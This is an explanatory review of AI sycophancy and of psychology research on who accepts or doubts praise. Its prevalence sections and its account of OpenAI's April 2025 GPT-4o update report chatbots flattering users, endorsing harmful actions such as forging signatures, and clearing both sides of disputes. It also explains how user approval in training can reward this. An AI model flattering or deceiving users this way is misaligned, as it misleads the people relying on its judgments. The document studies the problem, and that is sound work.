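# Individual differences in susceptibility to AI flattery, and what they imply for personalization

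## What is AI flattery, and how could it come to differ from user to user?

AI flattery is praise or agreement from an AI system that goes beyond what the system has grounds for. It occurs in chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, which run on large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to generate text. People bring these chatbots factual questions, business plans, draft essays and quarrels with relatives, and the replies often approve of the user more than an impartial reader would. Psychologists have long found that people differ in how they respond to flattery from other people. A chatbot that treats all its users alike would flatter those who are sceptical of praise as much as those who enjoy it. But assistants increasingly store information about their users and adapt to them, so the amount and kind of flattery could come to depend on the user.

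### When agreement counts as sycophancy

The technical literature mostly calls AI flattery "sycophancy". Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, trace the word to the Greek for "fig" and "show", and point out that its ordinary sense assumes a person who fawns in order to gain something. Psychologists use a related term, ingratiation, for trying to become more liked through praise, agreement or favours. But Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, attribute a language model's sycophancy to training data, optimization objectives and design choices rather than to intention. Definitions of AI sycophancy therefore have to be based on the reply itself rather than on a motive.

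Sycophancy here means a model's tendency to agree with, validate or praise a user when the case calls for correction or qualification. Agreeing that Paris is the capital of France is not sycophantic, because it is correct. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy by three conditions, all of them necessary: the user gives a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a view of themselves; the reply shifts towards that cue; and the shift reduces accuracy, scrutiny or due correction. Sympathy for a grieving user can meet the first two conditions but not the third, as can a change of answer after the user supplies good new evidence. Sycophancy can also be unpleasant to read, since a reply that goes along with a user's unfairly low opinion of themselves meets all three conditions.

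Many of the relevant conversations have no correct answer to check a reply against. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the term social sycophancy for affirming the user's actions, perspective or self-image rather than a factual claim. Their example is a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and receives the reply "You did what's right for you", which flatters the user even though it contradicts what they literally said.

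*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats praise and agreement as separate behaviours, since a model can call a user fantastic while correcting the user's arithmetic. Some experiments also don't require the praise or agreement to be excessive. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares an AI that actively affirms the user's views, whether or not they deserve it, with one that stays neutral. Results from such a design apply to agreement in general, and only partly to flattery.

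### One essay, three replies

Suppose a student uploads a draft arguing that the town should close its centre to cars. The opening is clear and the paragraphs are in a sensible order. But its main argument, that shops would earn more, rests on one shopkeeper's remark, and the draft ignores deliveries.

| Reply | What the student reads |
|---|---|
| Fair | The opening is clear and the order works. The claim about shop income needs figures, and you should deal with deliveries. |
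| Flattering | This is a superb essay, ready to publish. The argument about shop income is completely convincing. |
| Unduly harsh | The essay is confused from start to finish. You may not be suited to this kind of writing. |

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, offer a way to put a number on the second reply. They score the praise in a reply, P, estimate the praise that the situation warrants, W, and take the difference:

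excess praise = max(0, P − W)

A contribution warrants more praise the more its quality exceeds what one would expect from that person, so "great job" on a simple sum is fitting for a five-year-old but excessive for an engineer. If the student's draft warrants praise of 0.4 and the flattering reply contains 0.9, the excess is 0.5. The fair reply contains 0.4, so its excess is zero.

The harsh reply also scores zero, because the formula never goes below zero. That suits a measure of flattery, but it means the formula can't detect undue harshness, which may matter for some users. If people want others to see them as they see themselves, a proposed motive called self-verification, then a student convinced that they write badly might find the harsh reply the most believable of the three.

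People also do not fully agree on when warm praise becomes excessive. Vennemeyer and colleagues report a kappa of 0.742 between their own two annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two experienced schoolteachers, working only from the definition of praise, reached 0.581 with each other and an average of 0.454 with the research team. A system that fits praise to individuals has to pick a standard despite this disagreement.

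### How common it is

Cheng and colleagues conducted the largest prevalence study as the first part of their work. They gave 11 models three sets of messages: 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions. The forum's community had found the poster at fault in all 2,000 posts. For each model, they calculated an endorsement rate, which is the share of replies that affirmed the user's action, counting only replies that explicitly affirmed it or explicitly declined to.

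On the forum posts, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. They endorsed the harmful actions, which included lying about documents and forging a signature, 47% of the time on average. On ordinary advice, they endorsed the user's action "48%" more than humans did. Cheng and colleagues' chart shows differences from a human baseline of 39%, which suggests that the 48% is in percentage points. The model average would then be about 87%, rather than the 58% that a relative increase would give. Their headline figure, 49% more than humans, is about the mean of the three results.

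These numbers have two limitations. The rate excludes replies that were neutral or only implicitly approving, which were the majority. For the median model, only 885 of 3,027 advice replies remained, though counting the excluded replies in other ways gave the same pattern. The models are also old by now. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) list them as GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and seven open-weight models, and say they were tested between March and August 2025.

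Klem and Peters (2026) tested newer systems in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. They used the same kind of forum post and scored four behaviours: validating the user's perspective, softening criticism, accepting the user's framing of the situation, and moral sycophancy. To test for moral sycophancy, they presented the same quarrel twice, told once from each side, and counted the model as sycophantic if it cleared both tellers of blame. They ran every test both in the consumer apps and through the API, the programming connection that developers use and that most earlier studies relied on.

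| Model | Sycophantic in the consumer app | Sycophantic through the API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

These percentages pool the four behaviours and can't be compared directly with Cheng's endorsement rates. Klem and Peters acknowledge that some of the behaviour counted may be ordinary tact. Moral sycophancy is harder to excuse, because a model that clears both sides of a dispute in which one was at fault must be wrong about one of them. DeepSeek cleared both sides in 82.3% of cases through the API and in 43.0% in its app, so how much flattery a person meets evidently depends on the product as well as the model.

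Overt praise is rarer and depends heavily on the subject. Vennemeyer and colleagues found excessive praise in 15.1% of replies from GPT-5.4 and 12.0% from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude's rate was 0.3% on chemistry questions and 41.9% on moral reasoning.

All of these figures are averages over prompts that aren't tied to any particular user. Klem and Peters opened a new conversation for every prompt so that no history could carry over, which means their figures measure how a chatbot responds to a first-time user.

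### How approval becomes training

A developer usually trains an assistant in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good answers to sample requests. Then comes preference learning, which in its classic form goes like this:

1. The model writes two or more replies to the same request, and people choose the one they prefer or give ratings.
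2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. A common version gives each reply a score r and sets the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). A lead of one point means a predicted 73% preference.
3. The assistant writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

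This procedure does not record why a person preferred a reply. Suppose 65 of 100 raters choose the flattering response to the student's essay over the fair one. A reward model trained on their pooled choices will score flattery above fairness, and the assistant will learn to flatter all 100, including the 35 who wanted the fair response.

Researchers have commonly blamed preference training for sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on three open model families whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. On a benchmark of social sycophancy, the models scored between 41% and 53% after pre-training and between 75% and 84% after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then changed little. Across three benchmarks and three families, it raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points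 on average. The example answers that developers choose for fine-tuning seem to account for much of the sycophancy.

I would not stretch this result to every product, though.

The three models are small (3 to 8 billion parameters), and their developers trained them on published datasets. A company with a consumer app can also train on what its users click.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot, ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Staff changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) that night, and on Monday they started a full return to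 the older version, which took about a day.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable replies. The company had also seen cases where memory made the effects of sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy broadly.

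The warning signs had been weak. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, though some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. No pre-release test tracked sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease.

This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake, and several changes arrived at once, so it doesn't show how much the thumbs data contributed. It is consistent with the findings of Yang and colleagues. Earlier training may supply most of the tendency to flatter, while the balance of rewards determines how much of it remains in the product.

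Whether sycophancy has declined since then depends on the measure. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held long simulated conversations in the ChatGPT interface and found GPT-5 less sycophantic than GPT-4o. But a Russian press report by Gubailovsky (2026), *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more*, describes a Stanford re-test of 50 known model behaviours on 20 models released between 2024 and 2026. Almost half of the behaviours had practically vanished in newer models, but three had grown stronger, including agreeing with the user.

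### Four routes to a personal assistant

In its first response to the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised better training and more personalization. The company argued that one default personality could not suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. Personalization means adapting a model's replies to one user, and it can happen in four main ways.

- Training on a user's own feedback. The developer fits a reward model, or part of the assistant itself, to one person's ratings. In the essay example, the 65 would get flattery and the 35 would get fairness.
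- Stored memory. The system saves facts or passages from earlier conversations and puts them in front of the model later. A note that the student was upset by criticism last week could soften this week's reply.
- A written profile. The user, or the system, writes a summary of who the user is and what they like. ChatGPT's custom instructions are a version that users write themselves.
- Style settings. The user picks a personality or tone from a menu, such as a warmer or a blunter one.

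Only the first route changes the model or its reward. The other three change the text the model works from, which is cheaper and easier to undo. Users make some of these changes knowingly, such as choosing a blunt setting, but they may not know that their thumbs-up clicks have gradually shifted the replies.

Some researchers want to tailor sycophancy to each user deliberately. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes a project at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that separates numerical sycophancy, where the answer itself moves towards the user's belief, from verbal sycophancy, which is expressed through reassurance and tone. The team is looking for the level that suits each user, so an unsure new employee might get more encouragement than a seasoned manager. The distinction is useful because an AI can take a kinder tone without changing the facts. But the plan depends on knowing who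 benefits from encouragement, and a person's approval of a reply is poor evidence of that.

### What it means for one person to be more susceptible

A moderator is a trait that changes the size or direction of an effect. In an invented example, students rate their trust in an assistant from 1 to 7 after reading either the fair or the flattering reply. Among students with high self-esteem, average trust is 4.0 after the fair reply and 5.0 after the flattering one, so flattery adds 1.0. Among students with low self-esteem, the averages are 4.0 and 4.2, so flattery adds 0.2. Self-esteem moderates the effect of flattery on trust, and the size of that moderation is the difference between the two increases, 0.8.

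Now suppose that agreeable students rate their trust in the assistant at 5.0 without flattery and 6.0 with it, while disagreeable students rate theirs at 4.0 and 5.0. Agreeable students trust the assistant more with or without flattery, but flattery raises trust by 1.0 in each group, so agreeableness predicts trust without moderating the effect of flattery. Averages can also mislead by hiding opposite effects. If flattery adds 1.0 for half the users and subtracts 1.0 for the other half, a study that reports only the overall effect will show no effect.

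Moderators are also hard to detect. With two equal groups, the difference between their effects has twice the standard error of the overall effect. A study therefore needs about four times as many participants to detect a difference as large as the main effect, and even more to detect a smaller one. A study that finds no moderator may have had too few participants to detect one.

"Susceptible" is ambiguous too, because flattery can succeed in at least four ways. The student may like the assistant more, believe the essay is superb, come back with the next draft, or hand in the essay without revising it. Cheng and colleagues measured versions of all four and found average shifts on each. They asked participants how good the replies were and how much they trusted the model, how far they had been in the right in a conflict, how likely they were to use the model again, and whether they intended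 to apologize or make amends.

These outcomes can vary separately, and even liking depends on the form the flattery takes. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) had people read other users' conversations with chatbots and found three components of perceived sycophancy: excitement, obsequiousness and uncritical agreement. Excitement was associated with favourable impressions of the chatbot and obsequiousness with unfavourable ones, while the results for uncritical agreement were mixed. A user could dislike gushing praise but still like a chatbot that never disagrees.

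The distinction matters for personalization because companies can observe some of the four outcomes better than others. The user tests that OpenAI describes relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These track whether users like the replies and come back, but provide little information about whether users believe the replies or act on them. A student who clicks thumbs-up on the flattering reply but doubts it and rewrites the essay produces much the same data as one who hands the essay in unchanged.

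## Do people with negative self-views reject praise?

People with a low opinion of themselves tend to doubt praise more than other people do, though it usually still makes them feel better. A student who gives a flattering AI reply a thumbs-up but rewrites the essay anyway would fit this pattern. Much of the evidence comes from the psychologist William Swann and his students. Swann's theory of self-verification holds that people want to be seen as they see themselves. As Seih, Buhrmester and colleagues (2013) explain in *Do People Want to be Flattered or Understood?*, the theory implies that someone who thinks they are unintelligent should prefer a negative evaluation of their intelligence to a positive one.

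The rival view, self-enhancement theory, is that everyone wants favourable evaluations. The two theories predict the same behaviour for people who like themselves, because praise both pleases them and matches what they already believe. Testing which theory is right therefore requires studying people with negative self-views.

### Why protect an unflattering self-view?

Kwang and Swann (2010) argue in *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?* that people form their self-views by observing how others treat them, and grow more certain of those views as the evidence accumulates. A settled self-view then helps a person predict how others will react and decide what to attempt.

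A man who believes he is a poor public speaker might turn down wedding toasts and write out every word of any talk he can't avoid. If a colleague calls him a gifted speaker, the epistemic difficulty is that he may wonder what else he has wrong if he has misjudged something so basic about himself. The practical difficulty is that the colleague now expects a good speech, and he expects to disappoint them. He would find it easier to deal with a colleague who already thinks he speaks badly.

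According to the theory, a negative evaluation can hurt and still be worth having, because it confirms that the person understands their own situation.

People can protect a self-view by choosing company that shares it, or by trying to persuade the people they already know to share it. In *Identity Negotiation* (1987), Swann describes observers trying to confirm their expectations of a person while that person tries to confirm their own self-view. A 1982 study by Swann and Hill measured how much people disputed an evaluation out loud. Kwang and Swann report that resistance among its 24 participants depended on whether the evaluation matched the self-view (a correlation of 0.47) and was unrelated to whether it was favourable. In another experiment, mildly depressed people were more likely to ask about their weaknesses after favourable feedback than after unfavourable feedback, as though to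 correct the favourable impression.

When people receive feedback they tried to avoid, they can still discount it by deciding that it is inaccurate, that the evaluator is incompetent, or that it reflects the evaluator more than it reflects them.

### Choosing the unfavourable report

Early experiments used questionnaires to identify depressed people. Critics objected that students with high scores might not be clinically depressed, and that people in real misery might want praise more and confirmation of their negative self-views less. To address this, Giesler, Josephs and Swann (1996), in *Self-Verification in Clinical Depression*, used a structured clinical interview to confirm each diagnosis. They compared 28 depressed people with 25 who had low self-esteem but no depression and 20 who had high self-esteem.

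Each participant filled in personality questionnaires. The experimenter then said that two graduate students were each using the answers to write a profile of the participant, and handed over a short summary of each profile. One summary described someone well adjusted, self-confident and happy, and the other someone unhappy, unconfident and uncomfortable around others. Every participant received the same two summaries and was told there was time to read only one of the full profiles.

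| Group | Chose the unfavourable profile | Accuracy of favourable summary (1–11) | Accuracy of unfavourable summary (1–11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High self-esteem | 25% | 9.7 | 2.5 |
| Low self-esteem | 64% | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Depressed | 82% | 5.7 | 7.9 |

People tended to choose the summary they thought was more accurate. This is clearest among those with low self-esteem, who as a group found the two summaries equally accurate. All 11 who thought the unfavourable summary was more accurate chose it, and eight of the 11 who thought the favourable one was more accurate chose that one. A person's own judgment of which summary was accurate therefore predicted their choice better than a low score on a self-esteem scale did.

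The depressed participants wanted to read both the favourable and the unfavourable profile, so "reject" is too strong a word. On an 11-point scale, they rated their wish to read the favourable profile at 7.9, against 9.9 for the unfavourable one, and they gave up the favourable one, which they believed less. When the experimenter asked which of five attributes they would most like feedback on, every group leaned towards its strengths, although 58% of the high self-esteem group put their best attribute first, compared with 36% of the depressed group.

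Choosing the critical report also committed participants to only a few minutes of reading, which is much less than living with a critic. Some may have picked it out of curiosity, since a quarter of those with high self-esteem also chose it. The difference between the depressed group (82%) and the low self-esteem group (64%) was not statistically significant.

Other experiments asked people which of two evaluators they wanted to meet. In *Why People Self-Verify*, Swann, Stein-Seroussi and Giesler (1992) had participants think aloud into a tape recorder while they chose between someone who had evaluated them favourably and someone who had not. The researchers wanted to know their reasons, since a person might choose a critic in order to improve or to avoid a worse disappointment later. In two studies, people with positive self-views said they chose the favourable evaluator because that person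 would be pleasant and would confirm what they believed about themselves. For people with negative self-views who chose the critic, the best explanation was that they wanted someone whose opinion made sense to them.

It is less clear how strong the preference is. For the first of these studies, which had 81 participants, Kwang and Swann list correlations of only 0.13 for self-verification and 0.14 for self-enhancement. Taken alone, correlations that small in a sample of that size would not establish either motive. But the line above in their table lists the same two values for a different study of 227 people, so one of the entries may be a copying error.

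### Husbands, wives and dating partners

A stranger's opinion in a laboratory may matter little to participants, so Swann, De La Ronde and Hixon (1994) studied couples. They measured how closely people's views of themselves matched their partners' views of them, and whether this was related to intimacy in the relationship. Married and dating couples gave opposite results. According to figures reported by Kwang and Swann, intimacy among 165 married people correlated with the match between the two views (0.30) but not with how favourable the spouse's view was. Among 179 dating people, intimacy correlated with favourability (0.19) but not with the match.

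Married people with positive self-views were also less intimate with spouses who rated them extremely highly. This result is hard to explain with self-enhancement theory, which holds that everyone wants to be seen more favorably. The finding suggests that excessive praise can backfire even with people who think well of themselves.

Kwang and Swann attribute the difference between dating and married couples to the risk of rejection. Dating is a trial period, so a partner's criticism may mean that the relationship is about to end. A spouse has already committed, so their criticism is less threatening and can even be a sign that they understand their partner. But these findings are correlations within existing couples, and causation could run the other way. Spouses who are close talk more, and so may learn how the other person sees themselves.

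Commitment doesn't follow the same rule as intimacy. The meta-analysis includes a study of 198 dating people by Katz and Beach (2000), in which commitment correlated 0.88 with verification and 0.55 with favourable evaluation. Kwang and Swann expect the reverse for dating couples, and 0.88 is far from the other correlations in the category.

People may well want a partner to see them both favorably and accurately. Lackenbauer and colleagues cite research linking positively biased views of a partner to happier and longer relationships, and other research linking accurate views to healthier ones.

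### Praise feels good even when it seems wrong

By the mid-1980s, decades of studies had produced conflicting results, some favouring each theory. In a 1975 review, Sidney Shrauger had suggested that this was because some studies measured people's judgments about feedback, which depend on whether it matches their self-view, while others measured their feelings about it, which depend on how favourable it is. *The Cognitive-Affective Crossfire* (Swann, Griffin and colleagues, 1987) was the first to test this properly within one experiment, by measuring both in the same people.

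The experimenters recruited 106 students who had scored in the top or bottom fifth on a scale of social self-esteem, and dropped five who became suspicious. Each student read dull passages from a book aloud while an evaluator supposedly watched through a soundproof one-way mirror. Five minutes later, the student received a handwritten evaluation that the experimenters had prepared in advance. It described the student either as socially self-confident and at ease with strangers, or as anxious and doubtful of their social competence. The student then rated the evaluation and completed a mood checklist.

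| Rating (higher = more accurate, better mood, more liking) | Positive self-view, favourable feedback | Positive self-view, unfavourable feedback | Negative self-view, favourable feedback | Negative self-view, unfavourable feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the feedback (5–45) | 32.5 | 10.5 | 20.6 | 29.2 |
| Mood (0–89) | 67.1 | 55.1 | 59.9 | 52.0 |
| Liking for the evaluator | 12.9 | 7.0 | 12.9 | 10.1 |

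Students with negative self-views found the criticism more accurate than the praise and thought the critic was a more competent judge. But the criticism put them in a worse mood, as it did the other students. Swann and colleagues called this a crossfire between thought and feeling.

Students with negative self-views liked the person who praised them just as much as confident students did, but they disliked the critic much less than the confident students did.

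The result is less clear than its usual summary suggests. The students with "negative" self-views averaged 46 on a scale whose midpoint is 48, so most of them saw themselves as socially average. This may be why their accuracy ratings differed by only 9 points between the two kinds of feedback, while those of the confident students differed by 22. The claim that feedback affects mood regardless of self-view is also uncertain, because it relies on the absence of a reliable interaction in a sample of about 100 people. Favourable feedback raised the mood score by 12 points in the confident group and by 8 in the other, and a sample of that size could easily miss a real difference. The experiment also measured mood only by self-report.

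Even so, the crossfire appears in other studies, including in the feedback people seek. In one experiment that Giesler and colleagues describe, people with negative self-views felt sad and upset after unfavourable feedback and pleased after favourable feedback, but they asked for the unfavourable kind when offered a choice of further feedback. *Caught in the Crossfire* followed college roommates over five weeks. Depressed students reported seeking both more reassurance and more criticism than other students, and those who sought a lot of both were at the greatest risk of having their roommates judge them badly.

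### What happens when people can't stop to think

Comparing praise with a self-view takes some effort, because a person has to notice that the comment is favourable, recall what they believe about themselves, and check whether the two agree. The first step is quick, and the other two are slower. If this is right, anything that interrupts the comparison should leave people with negative self-views responding to praise as everyone else does.

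Swann, Hixon, Stein-Seroussi and Gilbert tested this in *The Fleeting Gleam of Praise* (1990) by asking people to choose between a partner who thought well of them and one who thought poorly of them. Some people were kept from thinking it over, either by being rushed or by having to rehearse a phone number while deciding (Swann, *The self and identity negotiation*, 2005). These people preferred the favourable partner, whether their self-views were negative or positive. People with negative self-views chose the unfavourable partner only when they had attention to spare. In *When Does Introspection Bear Fruit?* (1993), Hixon and Swann explain that people who can't consult their self-views go by how positive the feedback is.

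When distracted, people with negative self-views shifted towards choosing the flattering partner, which suggests that they were attracted to praise all along and that reflection had been overriding the attraction. If distraction had only made them careless, their choices should have drifted towards chance.

The evidence for this mechanism is thin, though. Kwang and Swann include only one of these experiments, which had 51 participants and a verification effect of 0.30, and an interaction between self-view and distraction needs a large sample to estimate well. The 1987 experiment gives only partial support. The effect of praise on mood was about 15 points when students completed the mood checklist first, but only 5 when they had already answered the questions about accuracy. Reflection may have made the praise less pleasant, but the passing of a few minutes may explain the whole difference,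 since it also appeared among confident students, who had no reason to doubt the praise.

### Which motive is stronger?

Sedikides and Gregg argued in 2008 that self-enhancement is universal and "prepotent", meaning that it overrides rival motives. A large body of work supports this view. People credit their successes to themselves and blame their failures on circumstances, expect their futures to be better than the average person's, and feel better after praise. Reviewers who think the matter is settled usually cite a 1993 article by Sedikides that reports six experiments.

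Kwang and Swann reply that five of Sedikides's six experiments can't settle the question because, as he acknowledged, he did not measure participants' long-standing self-views. In the remaining experiment, with 120 people, the figures were 0.50 for self-enhancement and 0.46 for self-verification. Kwang and Swann extend the objection to dozens of other studies. Roughly 70% of people have positive self-views, so a random sample will mostly prefer praise whichever theory is true. The objection is fair, but it makes those studies uninformative, not evidence for self-verification. It also implies that for most people both motives favor praise, which is welcome and believable.

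Their own meta-analysis pools only studies that measured self-views and allowed both self-enhancement and self-verification to appear. Self-enhancement is the average preference for favourable over unfavourable evaluations across everyone in a study. Self-verification is an interaction, the amount by which that preference is weaker among people with negative self-views. The liking scores from 1987 show both effects. Confident students preferred the favourable evaluator by 5.9 points, and the other students did so by 2.9. The difference counts as self-verification even though both groups preferred the favourable evaluator, so a positive self-verification effect doesn't mean that anyone preferred criticism.

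The table gives the pooled correlations after Kwang and Swann removed studies that they judged unsuitable.

| Outcome | Studies | Participants | Self-enhancement | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments about feedback | 38 | 3,974 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Feelings | 25 | 4,112 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Disputing feedback aloud | 1 | 24 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Seeking feedback or evaluators | 19 | 1,624 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
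| Relationship quality, high risk of rejection | 10 | 1,529 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Relationship quality, low risk of rejection | 5 | 862 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

The broad categories combine measures that gave different results. Judgments of accuracy, the closest measure here to believing praise, show almost no difference between the motives (0.31 for self-enhancement and 0.33 for self-verification). So people in general find praise more accurate than criticism, but people with negative self-views do so less or not at all. The advantage for self-verification in the first row comes largely from attribution, or whether people credit an outcome to themselves, where the figures are 0.14 for self-enhancement and 0.27 for self-verification.

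General mood depends much more on whether feedback is positive (self-enhancement, 0.31) than on whether it matches the person's self-view (self-verification, 0.05), but attraction to the evaluator depends about equally on both (0.34 and 0.35). Which feedback people seek depends on how researchers ask. Self-enhancement is stronger when people rate how much they would like to see each kind of feedback (0.41 against 0.27), but self-verification is stronger when they must choose one (0.32 against 0.18).

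Kwang and Swann report that nearly all these differences are highly significant, but their statistics look wrong. For each outcome, they divide the average difference between the two effects by a standard error. The published numbers match a standard error based on the number of participants, which is in the thousands, even though the differences vary from study to study and there are at most a few dozen studies. Using the number of studies instead gives rough t values that are still fairly large for feelings (3.0), high-risk relationships (2.7) and low-risk relationships (4.0). But the value for judgments about feedback drops from 17 to about 1.5, and the value for feedback seeking drops from 4.5 to about 0.5. By this estimate, self-enhancement is clearly stronger for feelings, while neither motive is clearly stronger for beliefs or choices.

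The exclusions also raised the verification effect on accuracy from 0.20 to 0.33. Two large studies that went against the theory were among those removed. Anseel and Lievens (2006), with 389 people, had found −0.08, but they had asked how useful the feedback was for self-improvement. Moreland and Sweeney (1984), with 166 students, had found −0.06 after a midterm exam. Kwang and Swann removed that study because it statistically controlled for how well the students expected to do, and self-views may work through those expectations. Swann and colleagues had earlier objected that splitting a class at the middle puts many students with good self-esteem in the "low" half. Each reason is defensible, but they all come from the theory's originator, who also co-authored ten of the 19 studies of feedback seeking.

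The meta-analysis also contains errors in the other direction. It lists the 1987 experiment at 0.28 for verification of accuracy, but the test statistic in the original paper implies about 0.67. The pooled figures are best treated as approximate.

### Certainty, the trait in question, and the risk of rejection

In *The Trouble with Change*, Swann (1997) argues that people seek confirmation of a self-view most when it is extreme and they are sure of it. He suggests that depressed people are thoroughly convinced that they are worthless. That would explain why the depressed participants in the experiment by Giesler and colleagues found the unfavourable summary more accurate than the low self-esteem group did, even though the two groups scored almost the same on self-esteem. This explanation is an inference, since the experiment didn't measure certainty. In the 1987 experiment, which did measure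 certainty, it made no difference.

The feedback also has to concern the same thing as the self-view. A woman may think little of herself overall and still know that she is an excellent cook. Self-verification theory does not predict that she will resist praise for her cooking, because the praise agrees with what she believes. Swann calls this the specificity matching principle, and Kwang and Swann excluded several studies for violating it, including one that measured social skill and then gave feedback on a spatial task. People can also seek verification of their global sense of worth, but a general self-esteem score poorly predicts how someone will take praise for one piece of work.

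Research on divorce suggests that global and specific self-views have different effects within the same marriages. Neff and Karney (2005) followed couples in two samples of 82 and 169 people. In Kwang and Swann's figures, spouses' agreement about a person's specific traits correlated modestly with staying together (0.14 and 0.17), while agreement about the person's global worth had essentially no correlation (0.03 and −0.06). Kwang and Swann's explanation is that a husband can live with a wife who thinks he is unathletic, but if she agrees that he is worthless, it is unclear why she stays.

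Rejection seems to be the strongest limit on self-verification. Rudich and Vallacher (1999) ran two studies of which evaluator people would choose to meet. In one, with 47 people, the verification effect was 0.36. In the other, with 50 people, the unfavourable evaluator also seemed likely to reject them, and the effect reversed to −0.62. People with low self-esteem avoided that evaluator more than others did. In *Self-esteem moderates preferences for accepting versus rejecting interaction partners*, Rudich, Sedikides and Gregg (2007) independently varied whether the feedback was positive or negative and whether the evaluator was accepting or rejecting. People with high self-esteem chose to meet a rejecting evaluator more often than people with low self-esteem did.

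People with negative self-views may want criticism only from someone who will stay. This idea accounts for the difference between married and dating couples, and for the results with roommates and strangers in the laboratory studies, where little was at stake. In the relationship research it is still partly a guess, because Kwang and Swann inferred the risk of rejection from the type of couple and the trait, and did not ask participants how likely they thought rejection was. They also chose this way of sorting the studies after seeing the reversal that Rudich and Vallacher had found.

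### Replications and a rival explanation

Researchers other than Swann have often found the basic interaction in feedback seeking. Of the nine studies in that part of the meta-analysis without Swann as a co-author, eight have positive verification effects, between 0.18 and 0.50. The exception is an experiment by Rudich, Sedikides and Gregg, with an effect of zero. Sedikides's own study is among the eight with positive effects. These results reasonably support the claim that people with negative self-views have a weaker preference for praise. They provide less support for the claim that these people prefer criticism, because several of the same studies found a large general preference for favourable feedback.

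More recent work examines how depressed people maintain an identity rather than which evaluators they choose. *Depression and the Adoption of Faux Depression Symptoms* describes two experiments in which participants were falsely told that depressed people see colours fade or, in another condition, intensify. Participants then gazed at colours, and the more depressed they were, the more they reported whichever change supposedly marked depression. In *Self-Verifying Depression in Retrospect*, Hart, Cease and colleagues (2023) similarly found in two preregistered studies that more depressed people remembered their past in ways that made them seem more depressed. Arens and Stangier (2020), in *Sad as a Matter of Evidence*, propose that people with clinical depression sometimes pursue sadness because it sustains their sense of who they are.

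These findings fit the theory but aren't directly about praise. A person who reports a symptom they have just heard about may be confirming an identity, or may be drawing a sensible inference from what the experimenter told them.

*Making Sense of Misfortune* (Callan, Kay and Dawtry, 2014) offers a different explanation of the older findings. It argues that people need to believe that everyone gets what they deserve, so someone who feels worthless will feel that they deserve bad outcomes, including criticism. In the first experiment, students peeled a label off a questionnaire to find out whether they had won or lost £3. Although the result was random, those who lost reported lower self-esteem and a stronger sense of deserving bad outcomes. Later studies linked low self-esteem and this sense of deserving bad outcomes to a preference for less favourable appraisals from others, and to choosing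 negative feedback during an ability test.

Both accounts predict that people with low self-esteem will sometimes choose criticism, but they disagree about why, and about how long someone must have held the negative self-view. Swann's theory concerns beliefs that people have held for years and rely on. In one experiment by Callan and colleagues, recalling bad luck was enough to make people want less favourable appraisals from those close to them. If that result is sound, some people may reject praise because they are having a bad day.

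In nearly all of the laboratory studies, the favourable evaluator was a stranger with nothing to gain, so participants who doubted the praise had little reason to think it insincere rather than mistaken.

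## Why does flattery usually work, and when does it fail?

Outside the laboratory, people who praise others often want something in return, such as a sale or a good reference. Research on ingratiation finds that recipients of such praise usually like the flatterer more for it, while onlookers usually don't. Flattery is less effective when its motive is obvious, but it seldom fails completely.

### The flatterer's dilemma

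The psychologist Edward Jones laid the groundwork for this research in his book *Ingratiation* (1964). According to Roos Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, Jones held that people usually ingratiate themselves to influence someone, for instance to get a date, a loan, a raise or a good grade. The motive is part of the definition, so helping a friend study for an exam counts as ingratiation only if the helper wants something in return, such as to borrow the friend's car.

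People mostly want things from those with more power than they have, so flattery typically goes from the weaker party to the stronger. This creates a dilemma for flatterers, because their reason for giving praise also makes it less believable. If an employee waiting for a promotion praises the manager's speech, others in the room will doubt the praise, though they might believe the same words from a visitor with nothing at stake.

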